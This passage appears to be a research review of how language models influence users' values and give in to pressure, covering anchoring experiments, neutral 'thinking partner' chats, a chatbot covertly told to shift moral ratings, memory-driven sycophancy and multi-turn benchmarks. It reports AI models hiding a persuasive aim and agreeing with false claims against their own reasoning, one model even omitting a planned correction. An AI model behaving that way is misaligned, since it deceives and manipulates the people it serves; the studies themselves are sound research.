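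Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, looked for anchoring in simulated price negotiations. A seller and a buyer, both language models, bargained over 161 items from an online marketplace, twice per item in each condition. In one condition, the researchers told the seller to open with a price above its target but didn't specify the price. In another, they also told the buyer about this tactic.

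Their measure, buyer utility, is 1 when the buyer gets its target price and 0 when it pays the most it should accept. The researchers placed that maximum 70% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. The results are easier to read as prices. For an item that the buyer wants for $100 and the seller wants to sell for $200, a buyer utility of u corresponds to a price of 170 − 70u dollars. The average utilities then convert to these prices:

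| Model on both sides | No instruction | Seller opens high | Seller opens high and buyer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $173 | $199 | $194 |
| GPT-4 | $156 | $194 | $185 |
| Llama 3 | $141 | $185 | $171 |
| Qwen2.5 | $169 | $197 | $183 |

A high opening offer raised the price for all four models, and telling the buyer about it reversed about a sixth to a half of the increase. Takenami and colleagues also tested o1 and QwQ, models trained to reason at length before replying, and found them less susceptible as buyers.

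These results show that opening high works against such models, but the reason is less clear. If both sides concede at the same pace, a higher opening price leads to a higher final price even if the buyer's valuation of the item never changes. The instruction may also have made the seller bargain harder in later rounds. Because a model played the seller, the simulations are only indirect evidence of how a human user's number would affect a model. The models all date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

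A simpler test gives a model a number and then asks for an estimate. Research on people often scores the result with an anchoring index:

index = (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

If the median rent estimate is 1,660 after an anchor of 2,000 and 1,180 after an anchor of 800, the anchoring index is 480 ÷ 1,200, or 0.4. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

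Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, computed an anchoring index for language models in 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment. The versions combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for handling outliers. Any of them could have passed as a sensible design. The index ranged from below 0, where answers moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

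Several of these choices could change the result. An anchor should have little effect on a model that has memorised the answer, but a model that has to guess may treat any number as a clue. The number 1,900 looks relevant when the prompt asks whether the rent is more or less than that, but not when the prompt mentions it in passing. Telling the model to answer like a human may lead it to imitate human anchoring.

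Some of the extreme scores may arise because the index divides by the gap between the anchors. If the anchors are 1,200 and 1,300, a chance difference of 120 between the median answers gives an index of 1.2, or −1.2 if the difference runs the other way. With anchors 1,200 apart, the same difference would change the index by only 0.1. The human range of 0.3 to 0.6 also describes typical effects, which vary less than scores from thousands of separate set-ups.

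Vaccaro presents the analysis as an illustration of selective reporting and takes no position on whether language models really anchor. Running another version takes a researcher seconds and costs pennies, so researchers can easily try many and publish only the three models that happen to agree. Vaccaro proposes preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their models, prompts and analysis before they collect data. Researchers who want to test many versions can list them all in advance and report every result.

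The negotiation study seems more reliable than a single anchoring question would be, because the effect had the same direction in all four models across a wide range of goods. But it covers only one kind of task and one way of introducing the anchor. Whether a chatbot would raise its rent estimate after the nurse mentions her colleague's 1,900 depends on the model, how she words the message, and how much information the model already has about rents in that city.

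## A neutral thinking partner: ten minutes of conversation and a person's values

The writing assistants that changed people's attitudes had instructions to favour one side. Rahman and colleagues instead told ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to help people think a problem through without recommending anything, then checked whether people's values had changed. In their preregistered experiment with 200 US adults, people who chatted for up to ten minutes gave more weight to personal interests than people who had only read an AI-written text. The difference had disappeared by the next task.

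### Schwartz's circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as broad goals, such as security or achievement, that guide a person across many situations. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* explains that people everywhere recognise the same values but rank them differently, so the ranking matters most.

The current version of the theory places 19 values on a circle. Neighbouring values tend to go together, while values on opposite sides conflict. Someone who badly wants power over others, for example, will often have to put equality second. Seventeen of the values fall into four groups, and the other two, humility and saving face, lie on the borders between groups.

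| Group | What it covers | Half of the circle | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independence, novelty, pleasure | Personal | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power over people and resources | Personal | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Social | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | Care for others, fairness, protection of nature | Social | Self-enhancement |

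The standard questionnaire has 57 short portraits of people, three for each value. Respondents rate each portrait from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples: a person who tries to support those they know, and a person who thinks people should follow rules at all times.

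Rahman and colleagues split the portraits into three forms of 19, so that nobody rated the same portrait twice. In a trial with 100 other people, the group scores from a single form correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with those from the whole questionnaire. The main measure, personal focus, equals the average of a form's seven personal ratings minus the average of its ten social ones. A score of zero means equal weight on the personal and social portraits. If the nurse's ratings average 3.86 on the personal portraits and 4.40 on the social ones, her score is −0.54. If two of her personal ratings are one point higher on the next form and the rest stay the same, her score rises to −0.26.

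### Three dilemmas and one conversation

The session had three phases and took about half an hour. In each phase, participants read a dilemma that someone had posted on Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and filled in a form. One poster had been offered a better-paid, more senior job in another city, but his partner liked the city where they lived. Another, aged 18, wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. The third had signed a lease two hours away from his household, which relied on him for half the rent and most of a disabled sibling's care. All three dilemmas set a personal interest against an obligation to others, as the nurse's job offer does.

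Only the second phase differed between groups. Fifty people each chatted with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, labelled on screen only as an AI assistant and "thinking partner". The models all received the same instructions, which named no values and told them not to promote values or recommend an action. The instructions described the role as "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them".

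Every chat opened with the same prewritten message asking for the main things to consider, so that participants wouldn't start by revealing a preference that the model might simply agree with. They then typed whatever they liked and could move on after five messages or ten minutes.

The remaining fifty people read a fixed text of about 350 words under the same "thinking partner" label, with no box to type in. The same three models had supplied its material by restating facts and considerations already in the post, and the text added none. Nobody had AI help in the third phase.

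### A shift that was gone one task later

All four groups began slightly on the social side, with average scores between −0.29 and −0.47. After the second phase, the three groups that had chatted were on the personal side.

| Model | Shift in personal focus, compared with the control group | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

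The effect size is the shift measured in standard deviations of the participants' starting scores. The ChatGPT figure would result if three of the seven personal ratings rose by one point and nothing else changed. The differences between the three models were too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance.

Self-enhancement accounted for most of the change, rising 0.54 to 0.59 points compared with the control group. Self-transcendence became less important relative to other values, but people's ratings of the portraits describing it hardly changed. They reported caring more about success and influence, and about as much as before about other people.

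*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed experiments that tried to change people's values, for instance by having participants analyse their reasons for holding one. According to Rahman and colleagues, those deliberate attempts had small to medium effects, about as large as those of these chats.

In the third phase, the differences from the control group ranged from −0.06 to 0.08, and none was statistically significant. The gap closed partly because the chat groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points and partly because the control group's score rose by 0.11, which accounts for about a third of the change. Measured around the whole circle, the chat groups' average profiles were still about 60% as far from their starting points as they had been right after the chat. Since the control group had also moved, this remaining distance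 can't be attributed to the chats. "Near zero" therefore means that the groups no longer differed, though people may not have returned exactly to where they began.

The chats also influenced the wording and content of the advice. The researchers compared each participant's advice with the model's messages in their own chat and in another person's chat with the same model about the same dilemma. The share of the advice's distinct content words that also appeared in the model's messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for the participant's own chat. The advice was also closer in meaning to that chat. The longest shared run of content words averaged fewer than two, so participants weren't copying.

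Rahman and colleagues treat this overlap as something people took from the model, but some of it may have started with the participants. If a participant asks about the partner's unhappiness at work, the model discusses it, and the advice then mentions it, the idea came from the participant. The comparison shows that the advice was related to the conversation before it, but not whether the participant or the model first raised the ideas they share.

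Participants did not detectably become more alike. The dilemma they were advising on explained 81% of the variation in a two-dimensional map of their texts, while the group they were in explained 0.6%. Their value rankings didn't converge either. People can all shift in the same direction and remain just as different from one another. The metaphor writers in Dong and Yakura's experiment did become more alike, but GPT-4o gave them finished ideas, whereas these participants each had a different conversation.

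In the third phase, people who had chatted differed less from one another than people in the control group did in how strongly they ranked some values above others, though the rankings themselves stayed as varied as before. This narrowing is hard to interpret because it appeared only after the main shift had faded. With fifty people per group, the experiment could also have missed a small convergence in rankings.

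Participants' opinions of the model didn't predict how far their values moved. Seven ratings, including trust, likeability and response quality, together explained 7.5% of the variation in the shift, which was not a statistically significant amount. People who had only read the fixed text rated the assistant about as favourably as those who had talked with it. A company that relied on user ratings would probably not have noticed that users' values had moved.

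### How a model can influence priorities without recommending anything

When a model answers a question about what is worth weighing, it has to choose what to mention, what to put first and how much to say about each point. Suppose the nurse asks this about the city job, and the reply has three paragraphs on pay, seniority and training, and one sentence on her father. The reply doesn't tell her to take the job, but she asks about seniority next because she has just read about it, and the following reply is entirely about seniority. After five messages, she has thought mostly about her career.

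Psychologists have long found that recently activated ideas affect how people interpret what comes next, and that this effect weakens with time. Rahman and colleagues use this to explain why the shift came and went so quickly. They also point out that the values active while someone makes a choice best predict that choice, so a brief shift could matter a good deal if the nurse signs the contract before it fades.

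This account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't confirm it. The researchers didn't report how much of each chat concerned personal or social considerations, so nobody can check whether people whose model wrote more about ambition shifted further. They found that neither the amount of text a participant received nor how closely the participant's advice echoed the chat predicted the shift.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that emphasis can change a choice. In the study, 336 people discussed US defence spending with one of three versions of GPT-4 Turbo. All three used the same accurate facts about the budget, but one framed them to favour cuts, one to favour increases, and one neutrally. Compared with people who used the neutral version, those who used the other two moved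 towards the side their version favoured.

A third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases, often ending up more committed to their original position. About a third of the people recruited never finished, so the exact proportions are uncertain. Still, the resistance suggests one reason a thinking partner might be harder to guard against. People can resist an argument they recognise as coming from the other side, but they find little to oppose in a list of things to consider.

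### Which explanations the design excludes

The control group read the same dilemmas, wrote advice and filled in the same forms, so these activities can't explain why the groups differed. No single dilemma or form can explain it either, because the researchers rotated both in the same way in every group. The AI label and machine-written text are also unlikely causes, since the control group had both. The control group's scores also rose slightly towards the personal side, so the fixed text didn't create the gap by making its readers more socially minded.

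The shift may have come from considerations the models raised, from having to respond to someone, or just from a few more minutes with the problem. The second phase took the chat groups 12.4 to 13.7 minutes and the control group 9.1, so people who chatted had more time to think. A chat could also introduce new considerations, while the control text deliberately left them out. No group talked the problem over with another person, wrote private notes for the same length of time, or read a fixed text with new considerations, so these explanations remain open.

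The direction might also come from what the three dilemmas have in common. Each was about someone whose own plans conflicted with what a partner or family needed, and discussing such a case with almost anyone may prompt the thought that it is that person's own life. Rotating the dilemmas doesn't rule this out, because they all have the same structure. The dilemmas also weren't the participants' own problems, and people with more at stake might be easier or harder to influence.

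Rahman and colleagues suggest that all three models moved people the same way because commercial models share the outlook of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, which tends to favour personal interests. Earlier measurements only partly fit this explanation. In August 2023, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues gave the same 57-item questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, and compared the results with those of 53,472 people from 49 countries. All four models put more weight on independence, which belongs to the personal half, than people did. But they put less weight on achievement and power, which make up self-enhancement, and self-enhancement rose in people who chatted.

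Those models are three years old, and newer ones may have different profiles. A model's answers to a questionnaire also may not match what it brings up when someone asks about a job offer. For now, though, the idea that users simply pick up the models' values doesn't explain the result well.

### A chatbot told to change moral judgements

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested a chatbot with a hidden aim of changing people's moral judgments. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated eight scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, participants talked for five minutes with a chatbot built on ByteDance's Doubao model,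 speaking aloud and reading its replies, and then rated the scenario again. For four scenarios, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the participant's rating. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot tried to lower it by bringing up motives, pressure from circumstances and ways to put things right. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot tried to raise it by bringing up foreseeable harm, duties and alternatives the person in the scenario had ignored. If it was exactly 5, the direction was random. The instructions presented the chatbot as a neutral ethics coach, told it to use questions and comparisons, and forbade it to reveal which way it was guiding people.

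| Conversation | People | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot aimed for a stricter rating | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot aimed for a more lenient rating | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated chat | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings moved in the intended direction and were still there two weeks later, while ratings after unrelated chats didn't change significantly. Effects on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved were weaker and inconsistent. Participants found the two kinds of chatbot equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude from this that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them, but people could notice the attempt and still like the chatbot.

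The immediate effect looks real, but the two-week result is less certain because of regression to the mean. An unusually high or low first rating tends to be followed by one nearer the middle, even without any intervention. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, the same direction they would tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the unrelated-chat scenarios into those rated above and below 5. Neither set had moved significantly right after the chat, so drift doesn't explain the immediate change. Two weeks later, the high-rated ones had fallen significantly, even though the chatbot hadn't pushed them down.

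The researchers argue that the persuasion lasted, since the persuaded ratings held steady over those two weeks while the others drifted. But if untouched ratings were moving the same way, the lasting difference is smaller than the table suggests. Their overall persuasion score doesn't resolve this, because it treated the two conditions differently. In the persuasion condition, any movement towards the middle counted as a success. In the unrelated-chat condition, rises counted as positive and falls as negative, so similar drift would largely cancel out. The follow-up comparison on this score was only just significant (p = 0.043).

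The two experiments measured lasting influence differently, so they can't establish that directed influence lasts and undirected influence fades. Teng and colleagues had participants rate the same scenarios again, and someone who found a good excuse for the manager may have remembered it two weeks later. Rahman and colleagues gave people new portraits after a new dilemma, where no particular argument would carry over. The two neutral conditions also differ, and we can't learn from a chat about cats what an even-handed discussion of the manager would have done. A fairer comparison would assign people to a persuasive chatbot, a thinking partner or an unrelated chat, then measure the same outcome after the same delay.

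### Reflection or unwanted influence?

A change in someone's priorities isn't harmful in itself. People often talk through a decision because they don't yet know what matters most to them, and experiments have found that just asking people to reflect on their values can change how they report them. If a friend asks the nurse whether she has thought about her career, and she realises that she has been ignoring it, most people would say that the friend helped. There is no special reason to treat her earlier ranking as the right one, since a worried phone call that morning may have strongly influenced it. On this view, the thinking partner helped her as a good conversation would, and the quick return only shows that it didn't change her deeper values.

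Teng and colleagues, by contrast, call the adoption of values from AI systems alarming and warn that people may gradually hand their judgement over to models. Their own chatbot illustrates the danger. It argued for leniency with one participant and severity with another about the same manager, depending only on each participant's initial rating. It selected its arguments to move that rating, and participants had no way of knowing what it had left out. This was true even though each argument may have been fair and the chatbot's instructions described the aim as making ratings "more justified and more reflective".

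No one gave the thinking partner such a rule, so the worry is uniformity rather than manipulation. The nurse's friends have different lives and will emphasise different things, which gives her some protection against the influence of any one of them. But models from three competing companies all moved people in the same direction, so asking a second model might not have helped.

One reasonable test of such a change is whether the person would still accept it after learning how it came about. Another is whether she would have reached the opposite ranking if the model had started with the other half of the considerations. The hidden rule in the Hong Kong experiment does badly on both tests. How the thinking partner would do is unknown, because participants learned the study's purpose only at the end and the researchers don't report asking whether they stood by their new priorities.

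How long a change lasts is a poor test by itself. A lasting change may come from a good argument that someone remembers, and a change that fades overnight may already have led to a signed contract. The nurse should probably wait a day before replying to the hospital and see whether the job still looks as attractive.

Rahman and colleagues warn that if a system records a user's values right after a conversation, the record may partly reflect what the conversation had just brought up. They suggest measuring values beforehand, or again after a delay. Otherwise the system could store a passing emphasis as a lasting preference and use it in every later session.

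## How a user's history and values redirect the model

According to *PersistBench* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apparently place their stored notes about a user at the start of each new conversation. Suppose the nurse once told a chatbot that she is the only responsible person in her family. Weeks later, she asks whether she was unfair to her sister. The old note is still in the context, and it could make the model more likely to say that she wasn't.

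Most tests of sycophancy would miss this because they don't include a user's history. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected real histories for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, first posted in September 2025.

### Two weeks of ordinary questions

The researchers recruited US college students who already used chatbots regularly and gave each of them a website with one continuous conversation with GPT-4.1 Mini. For about two weeks, the students sent it the text questions they would normally have asked another chatbot. Thirty-eight finished the study and passed its attention checks. They sent an average of 90 messages over 10 days, on subjects such as coursework, recipes, budgets and stress, and their conversations averaged about 34,000 tokens.

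Jain and colleagues then gave these histories to several models, asked new questions, and compared the answers with those the models gave without any history. They looked for two forms of sycophancy. In *agreement sycophancy*, a model affirms users too much, such as by telling them they did nothing wrong when they did. In *perspective sycophancy*, a model reflects the user's viewpoint too much, such as by explaining tax policy the way a conservative user would. A model can do this without telling users they are right.

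To test for agreement, the researchers took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The researchers rewrote the stories so that any student might have sent them, and ended each with a question like "Was I wrong?" GPT-4o marked a reply as sycophantic only if it didn't hint at any fault. Its verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

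Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation, and with a *memory profile*, a short set of notes about the student that a language model extracted from the conversation. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
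| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

With a memory profile, the share of cases in which Gemini found no fault rose from about 30% to about 75%. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, didn't change significantly with either.

The percentages come from a regression with extra terms for gender and politics. Strictly, they describe only the eight students who were neither men nor liberals. The extra terms weren't significant, but a sample of 38 could easily miss real differences.

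The researchers also tested machine-written filler conversations of the same length that contained nothing about the student. These raised agreement by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama, so a good part of a full conversation's effect may come from the length of the text alone. Llama's figures are less reliable because it produced nonsense with 55% of the filler texts and 38% of the real conversations, and the researchers had to leave those cases out.

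### Why a short profile had more effect than the whole conversation

A memory profile contains less information than the conversation it came from, so its larger effect is surprising. This may be because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, while the full conversation did not. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student, but they couldn't check because they didn't test the profile without the instruction.

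The notes themselves may also contribute. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with plain chat history, using synthetic conversations in which a user expresses a misconception. The memory systems made models more sycophantic, and the step that extracts the notes added substantially to this effect. A likely reason is that extraction drops context. If the nurse once claimed that antibiotics cure colds and the model corrected her, a note might record her belief without the correction.

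Jain and colleagues built their profiles with a simple method because companies don't let outsiders test their memory features. Commercial systems could do better or worse.

### Models reflect the politics they can guess

To measure perspective sycophancy, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, including immigration, taxes and abortion. Each student saw two answers per topic, one written with their conversation in the model's context and one without it, and rated from 1 to 4 how close each answer came to their own views.

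On average, the history made no significant difference. But the researchers had also asked both models to guess each student's politics from the conversation. The students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's guesses at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude's in 45%. When a guess was very accurate, the answers written with the history scored about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini than when the model had declined to guess. A history limited to topics like cooking and statistics homework gives the model no political views to reflect.

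That pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears. The same students graded both the guesses and the policies, and a student who grades everything generously would give both high marks. The regression has no term that fully separates such students from those whose views the model had reflected.

It is also debatable whether this is sycophancy. The user asked for one policy, and there are hundreds. Picking one that suits the user doesn't contradict any facts, although a user who only hears about policies that suit them will end up with a narrow picture.

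### When a user's wishes should change the answer

Suppose the nurse asks a chatbot to rank three job offers, and it puts the city hospital first because of the pay. She replies that she would rather earn less than drive far. The model then gives first place to a clinic twenty minutes from her father. This is legitimate steering, because the ranking is meant to show which job is best for her, and she decides how much pay to give up for a shorter drive.

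She then says that her pension will carry over to the clinic. The model points out that the contract she pasted in rules this out. She answers that she has been a nurse for fourteen years and needs the model on her side. If the model now agrees about the pension, it has given in, because neither her experience nor her wish for support changes the contract's terms. If she instead pastes in a newer contract that allows the transfer, the model should change its answer at once.

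A useful check is to imagine another user with the same documents and the opposite wishes. The model should rank the jobs differently for that person but give the same answer about the pension.

Many requests involve both values and facts. Suppose a city hospital wants a user to work nights, and she plans to drive two hours home after each shift to have breakfast with her father. The model warns her about driving tired. She replies that breakfast with him matters more to her than sleep, and tells the model to drop the subject. She can decide how much the breakfasts are worth and, within limits, how much risk to take with her own life. But her love for her father doesn't make her less likely to fall asleep at the wheel, and she could hurt other people on the road. A good reply would state the danger once, plainly, and then help her keep the breakfasts, perhaps with a nap before the drive or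 a shift that ends earlier. The model would be capitulating if it called the drive safe, but it would be overriding her choice if it refused to help until she gave up the breakfasts.

Stored notes make the distinction harder to apply. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant relies on a remembered belief or preference when the task calls for evidence or newer information. A note that the nurse likes short drives should affect next month's ranking of jobs but not an estimate of city rents, and the note may be out of date if her father moves.

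### Support and resistance in real conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) studied how often users' values come up in ordinary use, which laboratory questions can't show. It started with 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on judgement than on fact. Without any person reading the conversations, Claude models then labelled the values that users stated, the values that Claude's replies expressed, and how Claude responded to the users' values.

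AI News' *How does AI judge* reports that Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of cases. It reframed them in 6.6%, acknowledging the concern and offering another way of looking at it, often when people asked about relationships or their own wellbeing. It strongly resisted them in 3.0%, mostly when a request was likely to break Anthropic's rules. The other conversations involved milder support or resistance, neutral acknowledgement, or no values to respond to. Users stated no values in 54.9% of conversations.

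Huang and colleagues measured mirroring separately by checking whether Claude expressed the same value as the user, for instance "authenticity" in reply to "authenticity". Claude did so in 20.1% of supportive exchanges, 15.3% of those with reframing and 1.2% of those with strong resistance. Big Medium's *What are the “values” of AI* mistakenly gives 28%, the figure for strong support, as the mirroring rate.

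These numbers can't distinguish steering from capitulation. Big Medium quotes Anthropic as saying that mirroring is sometimes appropriate and sometimes "pure sycophancy", and that the results don't show which. The results also don't show the order of events. A user and a model may both bring up clarity just because they are editing a report.

The sample consisted mainly of conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* compared three newer models in 309,815 conversations, adjusting for the task, the topic and the values users expressed. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards deference and often matched the user's tone, while Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution and more often challenged false assumptions. The differences between models were small compared with the variation between conversations, but they suggest that the same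 message from the nurse would influence one model a little more than another.

### Twenty-five turns of pressure

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to play a user who is wrong and never gives in. The simulated user starts with a question that contains a false assumption. If the model under test corrects the assumption, the simulated user objects in one colloquial sentence, then reads the reply and objects again with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. The simulated user picks each move from 24 tactics, including appeals to common knowledge and to emotion.

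Tang and colleagues used 100 questions that contain false facts and 100 that assume a stereotype about a group. Another model scored every reply from 4 (firmly correct) to 0 (*collapse*). A reply counted as a collapse only if it stated the false claim in its own voice, as a general truth.

| Model | False fact: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
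|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The columns for false facts include between 2 and 8 questions per model that the model never answered correctly. Tang and colleagues think models defend facts less well because safety training penalises endorsing stereotypes, while no comparable training teaches them to stand by facts.

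In one run, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek correctly explained that they sense metal electromagnetically and still held firmly to this at turn 9, but at turn 12 it agreed with the user. In its written reasoning for that turn, it had identified agreement as a lie and planned to include a corrective note, but it left the note out of its reply. Across the four models with readable reasoning, the correct position was still present in the reasoning in 50% to 89% of the analysed cases where they gave in, depending on the model and the type of question, so the models had mostly not been persuaded.

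Each run stopped at the first collapse, so the totals could only rise with more turns, and the rise doesn't show that models weaken as a conversation goes on. GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed on 25 of the 100 factual questions in the first five turns and on 20 of the remaining 75 (27%) in the next five. After that, the risk fell to between 11% and 17% of the remaining questions in each block of five turns, perhaps because the model had already collapsed on the questions where its confidence was lowest. A persistent user still has many more chances to cause a collapse than a five-turn test allows.

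Emotional appeals preceded a weaker reply 44.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for faulty logic and 21.6% for plain disagreement. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, and it may have turned to emotion when the model's replies were already weakening. Adapting to the replies also seems to help the user. Against DeepSeek, a fixed script produced collapse within five turns in 20% of runs, while the adaptive user produced it in 50%. These rates apply to a determined opponent, since few real people would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns.

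### One challenge to a medical answer

A single objection is closer to everyday use. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) put 500 medical questions to five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They paired each question with a plausible false claim checked by a physician. In single-turn trials, the user made the claim along with the question. In multi-turn trials, the user contradicted the model after it answered. They ran 1.2 million trials in all, with different user roles, made-up sources and repetitions.

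The models agreed with the user's false claim in 6.99% of multi-turn trials and 2.53% of single-turn trials. The multi-turn rate covers only trials in which the model first answered correctly, and counts how often it then switched to the false claim. The single-turn rate counts all wrong answers that matched the claim, including those from models that may have answered wrongly without it. The 2.8-fold difference is therefore not a clean measure of the effect of an extra turn. Ping and colleagues also note that an earlier medical test found more sycophancy in single turns.

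GPT-OSS-120B stayed below 1% in both, at 0.41% and 0.81%. It also judged all the replies, which could have favoured it, but its ratings closely matched those of human raters, including a physician.

Models reversed their answers in 9.01% of multi-turn trials when users claimed to be physicians, and in 5.05% when users were laypeople. Some deference to a doctor is reasonable, since doctors are more often right about medicine, but here the medical claim was false every time. The effect of made-up evidence depended on when it appeared. Citing several fake sources with the question raised the rate from 1.99% to 3.08%, but using fake evidence to challenge an earlier answer lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67%. In their written reasoning, the models scrutinized the fake evidence more when they had an answer to compare it with. Simply saying "you're wrong" gave them nothing to check and led to more reversals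 than challenging them with fake evidence.

### Staying accurate without turning cold

A model could avoid capitulation by contradicting people and ignoring how they feel. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gives one score for unwarranted agreement and praise, and another for *calibrated validation*, meaning whether a reply acknowledges what the user has shared without exaggerating it or taking over their decisions. In one example, a user who believes the earth is flat has just been humiliated for it. A good reply says that the earth is round and also recognises that the humiliation hurt.

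Researchers tested eight recent models in 500 scenarios, each with five messages from a simulated user. With an ordinary prompt, failure rates in the scenarios that tested for sycophancy ranged from 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). Only Grok often failed on validation. When the prompt told the models to put accuracy first, Gemini's sycophancy failures fell to 7.4%, but its validation failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. With a third prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth, Gemini's sycophancy failure rate was 24.9%, and it had almost no validation failures.

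Pulipaka and colleagues wrote that third prompt to suit their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. The failure rates are also high by design, because the researchers built two versions of every scenario and, where they could, kept one that a model had already failed.

### Why a changed answer isn't always a failure

Some benchmarks count every change of answer as sycophancy. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 questions right. A user then disputes every answer, raising groundless objections to the 80 right ones and correcting the 20 wrong ones. The first model changes none of its answers, while the second keeps its right answers and accepts all 20 corrections. These benchmarks would give the first model a sycophancy rate of 0% and the second a rate of 20%, even though the second now has 100 right answers and the first still has 80.

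Pulipaka and colleagues found this in practice. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, counts any change in correctness towards its overall sycophancy rate, though it also reports changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong separately. When they repeated its method on 400 questions, it flagged 40 replies, and the grader recorded 21 of these as changes from wrong to right. Their own scoring cleared 20 of the 40. They checked those 20 by hand and found nine valid corrections and eleven correct answers that the grader had misread.

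A change from wrong to right can still be a bad sign, depending on why the model changed its answer. The objections in that test included invented citations, and a model that corrects itself because it believed one could be led to a wrong answer in the same way.

Counting changes can also miss capitulation. Pulipaka and colleagues scored 55 scenarios in which the user brings good new evidence partway through. They used the method of another benchmark, SYCON Bench, which counts how often a model switches sides. This method recorded a switch in 25 conversations, 14 of which had nothing wrong with them. In nine others, the model never switched but kept accommodating the user in smaller ways. In the nurse's case, a model might keep saying that her pension doesn't transfer, while praising her grasp of the contract and drafting an email to the clinic that treats the transfer as agreed.

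## How a model's earlier replies shape its later ones

If a model drafts an email that treats the nurse's pension transfer as agreed, that draft may lead it to treat the transfer as settled in later replies. Mehta and colleagues found signs of this AI-to-self influence in real chat logs. But the user's messages also change during an ordinary conversation, which makes it hard to tell whose text influenced a later reply. An experimenter can help separate the two influences by keeping one side's messages fixed and changing the other's.

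### One word carried into the next answer

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) gave 22 open-weight models a yes/no question, such as whether chess is a sport, and inserted an answer as if the model had written it. Armstrong then asked a second question about the same subject, such as whether chess is physically demanding. Each conversation had two versions, one with Yes inserted and one with No, and otherwise identical. The study covered 120 subjects with six questions about each, which gave 3,600 ordered pairs of questions.

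In 21 of the models, swapping the inserted word changed the probability of a second Yes by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. The direction of the change varied widely among the models.

| Model | Average change in probability of Yes | Pairs in which the second answer moved the same way as the first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71 points | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, before training as an assistant | 15 points | 93% |
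| Mistral 7B, after training as an assistant | 9 points | 48% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 7 points | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 points | 19% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 17 points | 12% |

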